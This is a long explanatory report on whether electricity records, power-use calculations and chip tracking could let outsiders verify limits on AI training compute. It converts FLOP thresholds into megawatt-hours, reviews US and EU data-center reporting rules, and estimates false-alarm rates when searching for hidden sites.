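# Can electricity, cooling water and chip flows verify limits on AI training?

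## What a limit on AI training is and what an outsider would have to check

A limit on AI training is a rule that restricts how much computation a company or government may use to create new artificial intelligence models. Supporters want such limits because they fear models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that could escape their developers' control. Rivals would have to keep to a limit at the same time, and they have little reason to trust each other's word, which is why physical evidence would be useful. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The chips draw electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat, and a cooling system has to carry the heat away, often with water. An outsider who could measure the electricity, the water or the deliveries of chips might be able to check a limit without seeing any part of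 the model.

### Training, inference and the machines that do both

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. A training run is the computation that creates or updates the parameters. Computers process large amounts of text, images or practice tasks and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve the outputs. Developers usually start with one long run, called pre-training, and then adapt the resulting model in further runs, called post-training. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, as when a chatbot answers a question.

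Training and inference both consist of very many multiplications and additions. Each is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. These totals are written as powers of ten, so 10²⁶ is ten times 10²⁵. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training compute of the most powerful models of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP. According to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists for the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the compute used to train the most advanced models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. If that pace held after 2024, the largest training runs of 2026 would use more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

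AI chips, or accelerators, do many of these operations at once. Analysts usually measure their capacity in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak. Real workloads never reach that peak, and the share they do reach is called utilization. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days, while 100 H100s would need about eight years. This is why a rule can limit either the total computation (in FLOP) or the speed of the hardware (in FLOP per second or number of chips).

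A data center is the building that houses the chips, along with the power supply, cooling and network links that let thousands of them work on one model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, estimates that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts continuously. The same chips in the same building can train a model one week and serve customers the next, which causes much of the difficulty in verifying a limit on training.

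### Three kinds of limit

The bluntest limit is a shutdown, in which the chips stay off. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, argued for stopping AI outright by targeting the chips in an opinion piece for Fortune (Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*). Some people who would prefer a milder limit also discuss a shutdown as a fallback. In a December review of the field, David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, who disclaims expertise, judged that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centers off and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the tools for checking a running data center are not ready. To verify a shutdown, an outsider has to establish that a site is idle, which for a known building is about as simple as verification gets.

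It is also very expensive for everyone who uses AI. A cap on compute allows training up to a compute threshold, which is the amount of training compute or computing capacity above which a rule applies. The outsider then has to estimate the amount of compute, and the error matters because a method accurate to within a factor of three cannot distinguish a run just under the cap from one at twice the cap.

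The remaining possibility is to ban training but allow inference, so that hospitals, programmers and everyone else keep the models they already have. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) comes close to this. Its draft agreement, built around the United States and China, would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current applications, although it sets a very low cap on training rather than a complete ban. Under this kind of rule, a data center could lawfully run day and night. An outsider would have to check what kind of work it was doing, and the total amount of work reveals little about that.

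### Thresholds in laws and proposals

The EU and California have both written training-compute thresholds into law. Under the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and requires developers of such models to publish safety information and report critical incidents. Neither law prohibits training above its threshold.

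Both laws are also being revised or contested. According to the newsletter The AI Report, an EU amendment in effect since July 27, 2026 postpones deadlines for "high-risk" systems, which fall under a different part of the Act from general-purpose models. In the United States, the dispute is over whether federal law should override state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses an AI developer's blueprint that would copy SB 53 and similar laws from New York and Illinois into federal law and bar states from setting their own rules. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) suggests that Washington was still debating the question on November 30.

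Proposals for international agreements go much further than either law. Koopmanschap and Barten collected eight such proposals, of which four, all from 2025, set numerical thresholds: the agreement by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table compares these four with the two laws. Its conversions from FLOP per second into H100s assume a round 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip.

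| Law or proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties above 10²⁵ | None |
| California SB 53 | Duties above 10²⁶ | None |
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring above 10²²; prohibition above 10²⁴ (10²³ for post-training) | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Prohibition above 10²⁵ | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | License above 10²⁵; prohibition above 10²⁷ | License above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (about 100 H100s); prohibition above 10¹⁹ (about 10,000) |
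| Aguirre | License above 10²⁵; prohibition above 10²⁷ | License above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s); prohibition above 10²⁰ (about 100,000) |

The strictest and loosest limits differ by a factor of a thousand. A cap of 10²⁴ operations would keep companies below a tenth of what the largest runs of 2024 used, while a cap of 10²⁷ would allow a run a hundred times larger than those. Electricity use differs accordingly, so a method that is good enough to verify one limit may be useless for another.

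Capacity limits can take effect before limits on total training compute. A cluster at the capacity limit where Miotti and colleagues' prohibition begins, running constantly at its theoretical peak, would take more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Sixteen H100s, which fit in two standard servers, would pass the monitoring level of Scher and colleagues in about 18 days at 40% utilization, but would need roughly five years to pass their prohibition level. One reason to cover clusters this small is that undetected chips can break an agreement if their combined compute exceeds the threshold, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out.

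### Finding sites, tracking chips and checking declared work

Wasil and colleagues use "verify" to mean detecting non-compliance. They ask that detection be early, before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage, and reliable, so that a violation would very probably be found. In practice, a method must also avoid frequent false alarms, because repeated warnings about permitted activity will tire the inspectors and make the inspected countries lose patience.

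What a verifier has to detect depends on where the chips are. At the start of an agreement, operators would report their data centers to the verifier. These would be declared sites, and all others would be undeclared. Computation that an operator does not declare is covert compute, whether it happens at a declared or an undeclared site. Koopmanschap and Barten use these distinctions to divide the verifier's work into three tasks.

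Finding undeclared sites means locating existing chips that no one has reported. The task succeeds when every facility above the threshold is known. Satellite images, electricity records, sales documents and informants can all help.

Tracking new chips means following each one from the factory to a declared site. This is easier because one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board's estimate. Successful tracking would also narrow the search for undeclared sites, because they could contain only chips made before the agreement.

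To check a declared site, a verifier has to confirm that known chips in a known building are being used within the rules. The verifier can ask for on-site inspectors, cameras, power and network meters, or a rerun of part of the declared work to see whether the results match.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as thresholds fall, the search for undeclared sites fails well before the other two tasks. The verifier already knows about a declared chip or a chip leaving a factory, whereas an undeclared site gets harder to distinguish from an ordinary building as it shrinks. Koopmanschap and Barten put the detection floor, the smallest site that a method finds reliably, at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents for an operator who makes no effort to hide. They acknowledge that this estimate comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Their survey covers only technical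 feasibility and leaves out consumer graphics cards, legal obstacles and what anyone would do after catching a violator.

Of the eight proposals in the survey, five include monitoring power consumption to find hidden sites, and six include tracking chip production.

### Why verification became a live question in 2026

Limits on AI training used to be a cause for academics, AI sceptics and opponents of local data centers, but in 2026 AI companies' own staff took it up. In June Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote that the world would do well to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28, signed by 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The letter asked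 the US government for tools to slow AI if that became necessary.

They did not propose that their own employers slow down first. The reason is the prisoner's dilemma in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). All the companies might prefer a slower race, but each loses ground if it slows alone and gains ground if it speeds up while the others hold back. An agreement changes this only if cheating would be caught. Fortune (2026) made the same connection between agreement and detection, noting that some experts had nuclear arms control in mind as a model. In September a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on AI companies to negotiate a common pacing framework that third parties could independently verify.

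In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators with employee-like access to AI companies, which he described as the key step for making any commitment verifiable (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He put coordination with authoritarian governments last in his plan and warned that their compliance would be hard to verify. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed legislation to slow it. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the government could block training that poses an unacceptable risk, and developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve later ones.

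A waiting period restricts what a company does with a model after training, so people inside the company would have to check it. A company that defied an order blocking a training run would need chips and power, which an outsider could look for. Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, but outsiders have only his word for that.

Opinions differ widely on whether the tools can be ready in time. Harack and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), thought rules on data centers could be verified within a few years, given serious effort. For one approach, building verification into the chips themselves, expert estimates gathered by the UN Scientific Advisory Board ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. A small group of engineers is already working on the technology, and Perrigo profiled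 them for TIME in August 2026 in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*.

### The chain of inference

Electricity, water and chip deliveries are attractive in the meantime because people already measure them. But a verifier has to accept four claims before using such a measurement to judge whether a training limit is being followed.

1. **Large training needs large inputs.** This has been true of every leading model so far, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires.
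2. **Outsiders can observe those inputs.** Chips and power lines are harder to hide than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Whether an outsider can pick out *this* building among thousands of other heavy users of electricity is less clear.
3. **The inputs reveal the amount and kind of computation.** Wasil and colleagues think that a good energy measurement could be converted into an approximate number of FLOP, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. As for the kind, the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that meters added to existing hardware cannot attest to what happens inside the computation.
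4. **Cheating on the inputs costs more than it gains.** An operator who wants a forbidden model badly enough may accept higher costs, slower training and some risk of discovery. Koopmanschap and Barten, who treat deliberate concealment only briefly, conclude that it leaves hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents a possibility that no verifier can rule out with full confidence.

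## How a computing limit converts into megawatt-hours

A compute threshold counts operations and an electricity meter counts kilowatt-hours. Getting from one to the other takes a division and a multiplication. Divide the FLOP by the number that one chip completes per second, and the result is the time a single chip would need. Multiply that time by the power the chip draws, including its share of everything else in the building, and the result is energy:

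**energy = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization) × power per chip**

Each term on the right depends on the hardware or on how well the operator uses it, so none has a single correct value.

### Peak speed and utilization

An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion FLOP per second (989 teraFLOP) on 16-bit numbers. Its peak speed doubles with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents how that research group estimates the size of data centers, warns that Nvidia normally quotes speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that doubles the figure but does not apply to most work, so the speed on a data sheet may need to be halved.

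Utilization varies more. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports tests in which 128 H100s trained a model the size of GPT-3. Utilization at 16 bits rose from 34% to 54% during 2024, solely because Nvidia's software improved. Benchmarks overstate the utilization of real training runs, though. A larger model, Llama 3 405B, also reached 54% in the tests, but its developer, Meta, got 41% in the real training run on 16,000 chips. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by EPRI, the US electric power research institute, and Epoch AI, puts most large runs at 30 to 40%.

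Some recent runs fall well below 40%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pre-training on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or 18% after counting the slow periods that follow each restart. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a much smaller model trained on older A100 chips, reports an average of about 21% and a best of 31%. So 40% is a fair assumption for a large, well-run job on H100s, but generous for many others.

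A rule that limits FLOP would also have to specify which operations count. The Beam figures include only the operations that the model's mathematics requires, and leave out those that the chips repeat to save memory, though the repeats also use electricity. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, count every operation the hardware executes, because that is what affects a power reading.

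### Power per chip

Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, but the rest of the server also draws power. A common server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, and EPRI puts the figure for large clusters at around 1,500 watts per chip. That fits xAI's Memphis data center, which drew up to 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s.

Cooling and electrical losses add to the electricity the computers use. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. Epoch AI's *Estimation* cites an average of 1.14 for specialised AI data centers in 2023. Google averaged 1.09 in 2025, while Epoch assumes 1.4 at peak for operators outside the largest cloud companies, since cooling uses the most power on hot days. For sites with Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch multiplies the chip's power by 1.53 to include the rest of the server,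 by 1.14 for other computing equipment and by a PUE of 1.4. The building then needs 2.44 watts for every watt that goes to a chip.

Actual power draw is lower than these ratings. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers average around 70% of their rated power. The worked example below uses a total of 1.4 kilowatts per H100, between a realistic average of about 1.3 and a peak of 1.5 or more.

### From 10²⁶ FLOP to 98 gigawatt-hours

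At 40% utilization, an H100 sustains 396 teraFLOP per second. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one chip 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 70 million hours. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the run uses 98 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 98,000 megawatt-hours. To finish in 90 days, the operator needs about 32,500 chips drawing 45.5 megawatts.

The relation is linear, so each tenfold step in the limit moves every other column by ten:

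| Training compute (FLOP) | H100 chip-hours | Energy | Chips for a 90-day run | Power for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.7 million | 0.98 GWh | 325 | 0.455 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 7 million | 9.8 GWh | 3,250 | 4.55 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 70 million | 98 GWh | 32,500 | 45.5 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 700 million | 980 GWh | 325,000 | 455 MW |

The first row is the prohibition level in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the second is the level above which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk, and the third is the threshold in California's SB 53. *An International Agreement* notes that two capable open models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the formula converts to about 4 and 5 GWh. The draft agreement would start monitoring at 10²² FLOP, or just under 10 MWh, which is slightly less than the 10.8 MWh the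 average American household used in 2022.

### The same limit on a newer chip

The H100 is an outdated reference chip. By January 2026 it accounted for less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue and the B300 for most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Nvidia has since put a newer generation, Rubin, on sale. Nvidia lists Rubin's peak as 4,000 teraFLOP per second at 16 bits and 17,500 at 8 bits, and says a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 of the chips. If the 100 megawatts cover the whole site, each chip accounts for 2.5 kilowatts.

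Number format matters as much as the chip does, because Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers. Here is the 10²⁶ row again:

| Chip and number format | Utilization | Energy | Chips for a 90-day run | Power for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | 98 GWh | 32,500 | 45.5 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | 40% | 49 GWh | 16,200 | 22.7 MW |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 40% | 43 GWh | 8,000 | 20.1 MW |
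| Rubin, 8-bit | 40% | 9.9 GWh | 1,800 | 4.6 MW |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 20% | 20 GWh | 3,700 | 9.2 MW |

The fourth row is probably too optimistic, so the last row assumes lower utilization. Using shorter numbers raises a chip's peak speed more than its real speed, because the chip spends more of its time waiting for data. In the GPT-3 tests that Patel and Nishball reported, H100s reached 54% utilization at 16 bits but only 39.5% at 8 bits. Energy per token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 3.63 joules to 2.46, a saving of about a third rather than the half implied by the data sheet. Even if Rubin reaches only 20% utilization at 8 bits, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes a fifth of the electricity in the H100 example.

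### Published estimates for real runs

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run in Epoch AI's data, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The H100 formula gives 490 GWh for this run. Epoch AI estimates 310 GWh, based on 246 million H100-hours, 700 watts per chip, a factor of 2.03 for other hardware, a PUE of 1.2 and an average draw of three quarters of the peak.

Most of the gap comes from the chip-hours. To fit 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP into 246 million chip-hours, each H100 would have to sustain 57% of its 16-bit peak, which is higher than the best benchmark above, or 29% of its 8-bit peak, which is unremarkable. Most likely, xAI used 8-bit numbers for much of the work, or one of Epoch's two inputs is wrong. Epoch says both inputs rest largely on public statements from xAI that are "often vague".

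For Llama 3 405B, the two methods agree almost exactly. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens require 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 36 GWh by the formula. Patel and Nishball's 8.8 joules per token gives 37 GWh. The match is partly luck. Patel and Nishball used 54% utilization and an energy figure that implies about 1.9 kilowatts per chip, while the formula uses 40% and 1.4 kilowatts, and the two differences cancel. With their power figure and the 41% utilization Meta achieved, the estimate would be 48 GWh.

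Among newer models, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) has an energy estimate from its Swiss developers. They logged roughly 2 million chip-hours for the main training runs and assumed 560 watts per chip module, which gives 1.1 GWh. That figure covers only the modules. With everything included, at 1.4 kilowatts per module, the same hours would come to 2.8 GWh. The project as a whole had an allocation of 9 million chip-hours.

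For older hardware, the H100 formula errs in the other direction and underestimates energy use. The chip-hours and utilization reported in *EngGPT2* imply that pre-training took about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, for which the formula predicts 54 megawatt-hours. An A100 is rated at 400 watts, and doubling that for overhead and multiplying by the chip-hours gives roughly 190 megawatt-hours.

Analysts calculated all of these figures by multiplying an assumed power per chip by known or guessed chip-hours, and none was metered. Their rough agreement is therefore better evidence that analysts make similar assumptions than that the assumptions are right. To settle whether they are right, someone would have to publish a meter reading for a large training run along with its FLOP count.

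### Trading power for time

Energy is power multiplied by time, and a limit on total FLOP fixes only the energy, not the power or the time. The 98 GWh in the H100 example could be 137 megawatts for a month, 45.5 for 90 days, 11 for a year or under 6 for two years. A 10-megawatt site holds about 7,100 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. Running at full power for a year, they perform 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 10% below California's threshold.

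Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest detectable site, if its operator is not hiding it, also draws roughly 10 megawatts. They allow about 1 kilowatt per H100, so their site holds 10,000 chips. A 10-megawatt site with Rubin chips running at 8 bits would reach 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 20% utilization and 9 × 10²⁶ at 40%, a range that includes Grok 4's training compute.

Epoch AI finds that data centers typically average 60 to 80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A verifier who takes the megawatts from a building permit and assumes full use will therefore overstate the energy used.

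Past large models also show that power draw does not rise in proportion to training compute. According to EPRI, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster drawing 22 megawatts, and xAI trained Grok 3 with about 20 times the compute on only about seven times the power, because the run was longer and the chips were more efficient. DeepSeek-V3 matched Llama 3 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of its compute and about 3 megawatts. At the low end, *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that training a national model in Brazil or Mexico would draw between 0.41 megawatts (for 150 days on H100s) and 1.49 megawatts (for 90 days on A100s). Most industrial parks in those countries' second-tier cities could supply either load.

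Developers build 150-megawatt clusters because training slowly would put them behind their competitors. EPRI expects training runs to lengthen more slowly from now on, since they already exceed 100 days and a developer who waits much longer falls behind. But a limit that held rivals back would relieve some of that pressure, and a patient violator could then use a smaller site.

A limit on computing capacity, by contrast, restricts FLOP per second, so it converts directly into megawatts regardless of how long the chips run. The prohibition in *A Narrow Path* starts at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, a capacity that draws 14 megawatts on H100s. The power still depends on the chip, and the same capacity draws 1.4 megawatts on Rubins at 8 bits.

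### Working backwards from the bill

A verifier who has only an electricity bill for 100 GWh can run the formula in reverse to estimate how much training that electricity could have powered, but the uncertainties in the terms multiply. For H100s, the table assumes 20 to 54% utilization at 16 bits and up to 43% at 8 bits, with 1.28 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip. For Rubin, it assumes at most 40% utilization and 2.5 kilowatts per chip.

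| What the verifier knows | Training compute that 100 GWh could supply | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are H100s using 16-bit numbers | 5 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3 |
| The chips are H100s | 5 × 10²⁵ to 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 5 |
| Only the bill (H100s or Rubins, 16-bit or 8-bit) | 5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ | 20 |

Twenty is a low estimate. Training with 4-bit numbers, which Rubin supports at twice its 8-bit speed, would double the top of the range, and using A100s would lower the bottom to about 3 × 10²⁵. The likely range is no narrower, because an operator who wants to save money will choose new chips, low-precision numbers and good software together, so their effects won't partly cancel as random errors would. The energy per operation also varies on a given chip, as Kimpson and colleagues point out.

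Knowing which chips are in the building would narrow the range from a factor of 20 to about 5 for H100s or 9 for Rubins, but a more accurate meter would not narrow it.

All of this assumes that one training run used all the electricity, which is never true. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that final training runs made up less than a quarter of research and development computing at each of three AI companies, including OpenAI. The rest went to experiments and abandoned models. Many sites also serve customers. The lower end of the range is therefore zero, because a data center can use 100 GWh on inference without training any models.

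The upper end is more useful because it limits how much computing a site could have done with the electricity it used. On the assumptions in the table, a site that used less than 10 GWh in a year, an average of 1.1 megawatts, cannot have performed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. Electricity bills alone could therefore be enough to rule out many small data centers. For a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold falls to 0.1 GWh, about what nine American households use in a year, and bills alone would rule out almost none.

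## Finding undeclared data centers through electricity records

To find an undeclared data center, a verifier has to start with all electricity customers and pick out those that might be running AI chips. Most countries have records of large electricity users. But utilities, regulators and statisticians keep these records for billing, planning and energy policy, and each kind has gaps that matter in a search for undeclared data centers.

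### Who records a large load

The most basic record is the utility's meter data, which shows the address, the account holder and the energy used each month. A smart meter also records use in each hour or quarter-hour. The utility can't tell from these readings what the electricity powers, but it can see how the load varies over time. Most commercial buildings use much less at night, whereas a data center draws nearly the same power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this high, steady draw as the pattern to look for.

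Large data centers are visible on the grid. *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026) reports that very large ("hyperscale") data centers use at least a tenth of the electricity sold in at least four US states.

A new large user also has to ask for a connection, often years before it needs the power. In the request, the developer states how much power it wants, where and when, which could give a verifier early warning. But many requests are for projects that nobody will build. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes special tariffs and other measures meant to weed them out. Developers may also apply in several places for one project. David Rosner, as chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), wrote to six grid operators asking, among other things, how they avoid counting such requests twice. Requests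 also cover only new or enlarged connections, so a verifier can't use them to detect a change in how a site uses the power from its existing connection.

Operators who generate their own power usually need an air-quality permit for the generators. The permit lists the number and size of the generators but not what they will power, and it can be issued after they are installed. At xAI's Memphis data center, the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 gas turbines from the air in spring 2025, before the county had permitted any. In July the county issued a permit for 15.

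Some US regulators now want a list of the largest electricity users. In July 2026, PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states, proposed a registry that would let it cut power to large users during shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). FERC has since approved a rule requiring utilities to report users of 50 megawatts or more, according to a Taiwanese news report (商傳媒, 2026, *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管*). Fifty megawatts is enough for about 36,000 H100s, so the rule will miss many sites that matter for a training limit.

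### The proposed US survey

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, has proposed a much lower threshold. Its annual survey, Form EIA-872, proposed on November 27, 2026, would cover every US data center whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 megawatt. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency expects 1,400 filers, who would together spend 12,200 hours a year on the forms, or just under nine hours each. A data center can be a whole building or a separate part of one, and 商傳媒 adds that a campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report.

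EIA plans to run the survey in 2027, collecting data for the previous year. Comments close on January 26, and the agency has not published its questions or said that answering will be compulsory. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, however, EIA (2026) described its voluntary trial surveys as a step towards "a nationwide mandatory survey". Those trials asked about annual electricity use, on-site generation, floor area, servers and PUE. Warren's office had argued that a 1974 law already lets the agency demand data from large energy users.

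A more basic problem with using the survey to find data centers is that EIA can only send a form to those it knows about. When the agency tried surveying 50 data center buildings as part of its 2018 survey of commercial buildings, it concluded that reliable statistics would require a high-quality list of sites and the industry's cooperation (EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021)). The 2026 trials also started from a list, for which EIA identified 196 companies in three regions and asked each about at least one of its sites (EIA 2026). An operator with a secret data center would not report it.

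Confidentiality is another obstacle. EIA would publish only aggregate figures, under a 2018 law that restricts data collected this way to statistical use, so a verifier could not obtain the entry on a suspicious building. The Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman introduced in late October, would have EIA publish information on data centers, including their owners and their energy and water use. Edwards (2026) reports in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use* that companies could be fined up to $1 million a day for missing or misleading reports. The published information would be far more useful to a verifier than aggregate figures, but the bill has not become law.

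Utilities are a more promising source because they know their customers whether or not those customers fill in forms. They already report their sales to EIA every year on Form 861. According to 商傳媒, a bill that Congress passed on December 1, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), directs EIA to add computing sites to that form. *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers* (Vincent, 2026) describes the data center provisions of this broad energy law as "buried" in the text. A utility would still have to recognise a computing site before it could report it.

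### What Europe already collects

Since 2024, the European Union has required operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report each year under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024). They must give the data center's owner, municipality, floor area, total energy use and the energy used by the computers alone.

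The measurement rules suit verification better than a utility bill would. Operators must meter every supply that enters the data center, including backup generation, so a site that makes its own power still has to report it. They must also keep records of their meters and measurement points for ten years, which an inspector could check.

Compliance has been poor. About 770 sites, roughly 36% of those eligible, took part in the first round, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. Uptime Institute, a data center advisory company, reports that several of the largest cloud companies refused to take part and told the landlords they rent space from not to report on them either. They had some reason to doubt the promise of confidentiality, since the Netherlands published all of its operators' 2024 forms.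 Since legitimate companies withheld energy data even in a friendly jurisdiction, rival governments can hardly expect full answers about AI training.

European data would also come too late to stop a training run. Operators report by May 15 on the previous calendar year. If a 90-day run began in January 2027, operators would first report its electricity use in May 2028, as part of an annual total and more than a year after the run ended.

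Both reporting systems use thresholds designed for energy policy. This table shows how much a site just under each threshold could compute in a year. It uses the assumptions from the worked example for H100s and from the cautious case for Rubins (8-bit numbers, 20% utilization).

| Record | Smallest site covered | FLOP in a year, H100s | FLOP in a year, Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|
| US registry of large loads (PJM) | 50 MW | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |
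| Proposed EIA survey | 1 MW | 9 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
| EU reporting | 0.5 MW | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |

On these assumptions, the EIA survey would therefore cover any site that could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year. Both surveys would miss some sites that could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement's limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored buildings is lower still, at about 22 kilowatts, or about 1/45 of the EIA threshold.

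### From an unusual bill to an inspection

Electricity records look more useful as one clue among several than on their own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists power monitoring as one way to locate chips, alongside supply-chain tracking, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site. If inspections are available, an electricity record only has to be odd enough to justify a visit, rather than prove that a building contains AI chips. For example, a warehouse that draws 10 megawatts all night would justify a visit, and an inspector could find out in an afternoon whether it holds AI chips.

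Electricity records are also easier to share than intelligence. A government that accuses a rival on the basis of an intercepted message may lose its source, so it may stay silent. Sharing a utility bill doesn't expose an informant or reveal a model's design, so both sides can look at the same figures.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a site that looks like an ordinary building from above may still have an abnormal electricity bill, and vice versa. The two signals fail for different reasons, so a verifier who checks both can narrow the list of suspected sites further than by checking either alone.

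A verifier can use satellites without permission but needs a utility's cooperation to get electricity records. Two state-owned companies deliver nearly all of China's electricity, so a foreign verifier who asked them for data would be relying on the government under inspection. The verifier could compare the figures with power station output or meter the substations directly, but the agreement would have to grant the necessary access in advance. Electricity records are much stronger evidence when a government uses them to police its own companies.

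### How many alarms would be false

Far more lawful sites resemble a small hidden data center than a large one. Koopmanschap and Barten take their counts from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The range for the large sites is a 70% confidence interval and is probably too low, because the data left out many company-owned and Chinese sites. The numbers have surely grown since. At 0.1 megawatts, a hidden site would also resemble supermarkets, telephone exchanges and other mid-size businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations, and the United States alone has millions of mid-size commercial customers.

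Suppose ten hidden AI sites exist, and the verifier has a test that flags 90% of hidden sites and only 5% of lawful ones. The test would find nine of the ten. The number of lawful sites it also flags depends on where the verifier looks. In the last row, two million is a round number for the ordinary customers.

| Where the verifier looks | Lawful sites | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
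|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers above 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | 17 to 66 | 12 to 35% |
| Data centers above 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | 500 to 1,500 | 0.6 to 1.8% |
| All customers near 0.1 MW | 2 million | 100,000 | 0.009% |

Above 10 megawatts, inspectors would make 26 to 75 visits to find nine hidden sites, which is practical. At 0.1 megawatts, they would make about 11,000 visits for each hidden site they found. Even a test that flagged one lawful customer in a thousand would produce 2,000 false alarms, or more than 200 for every hidden site.

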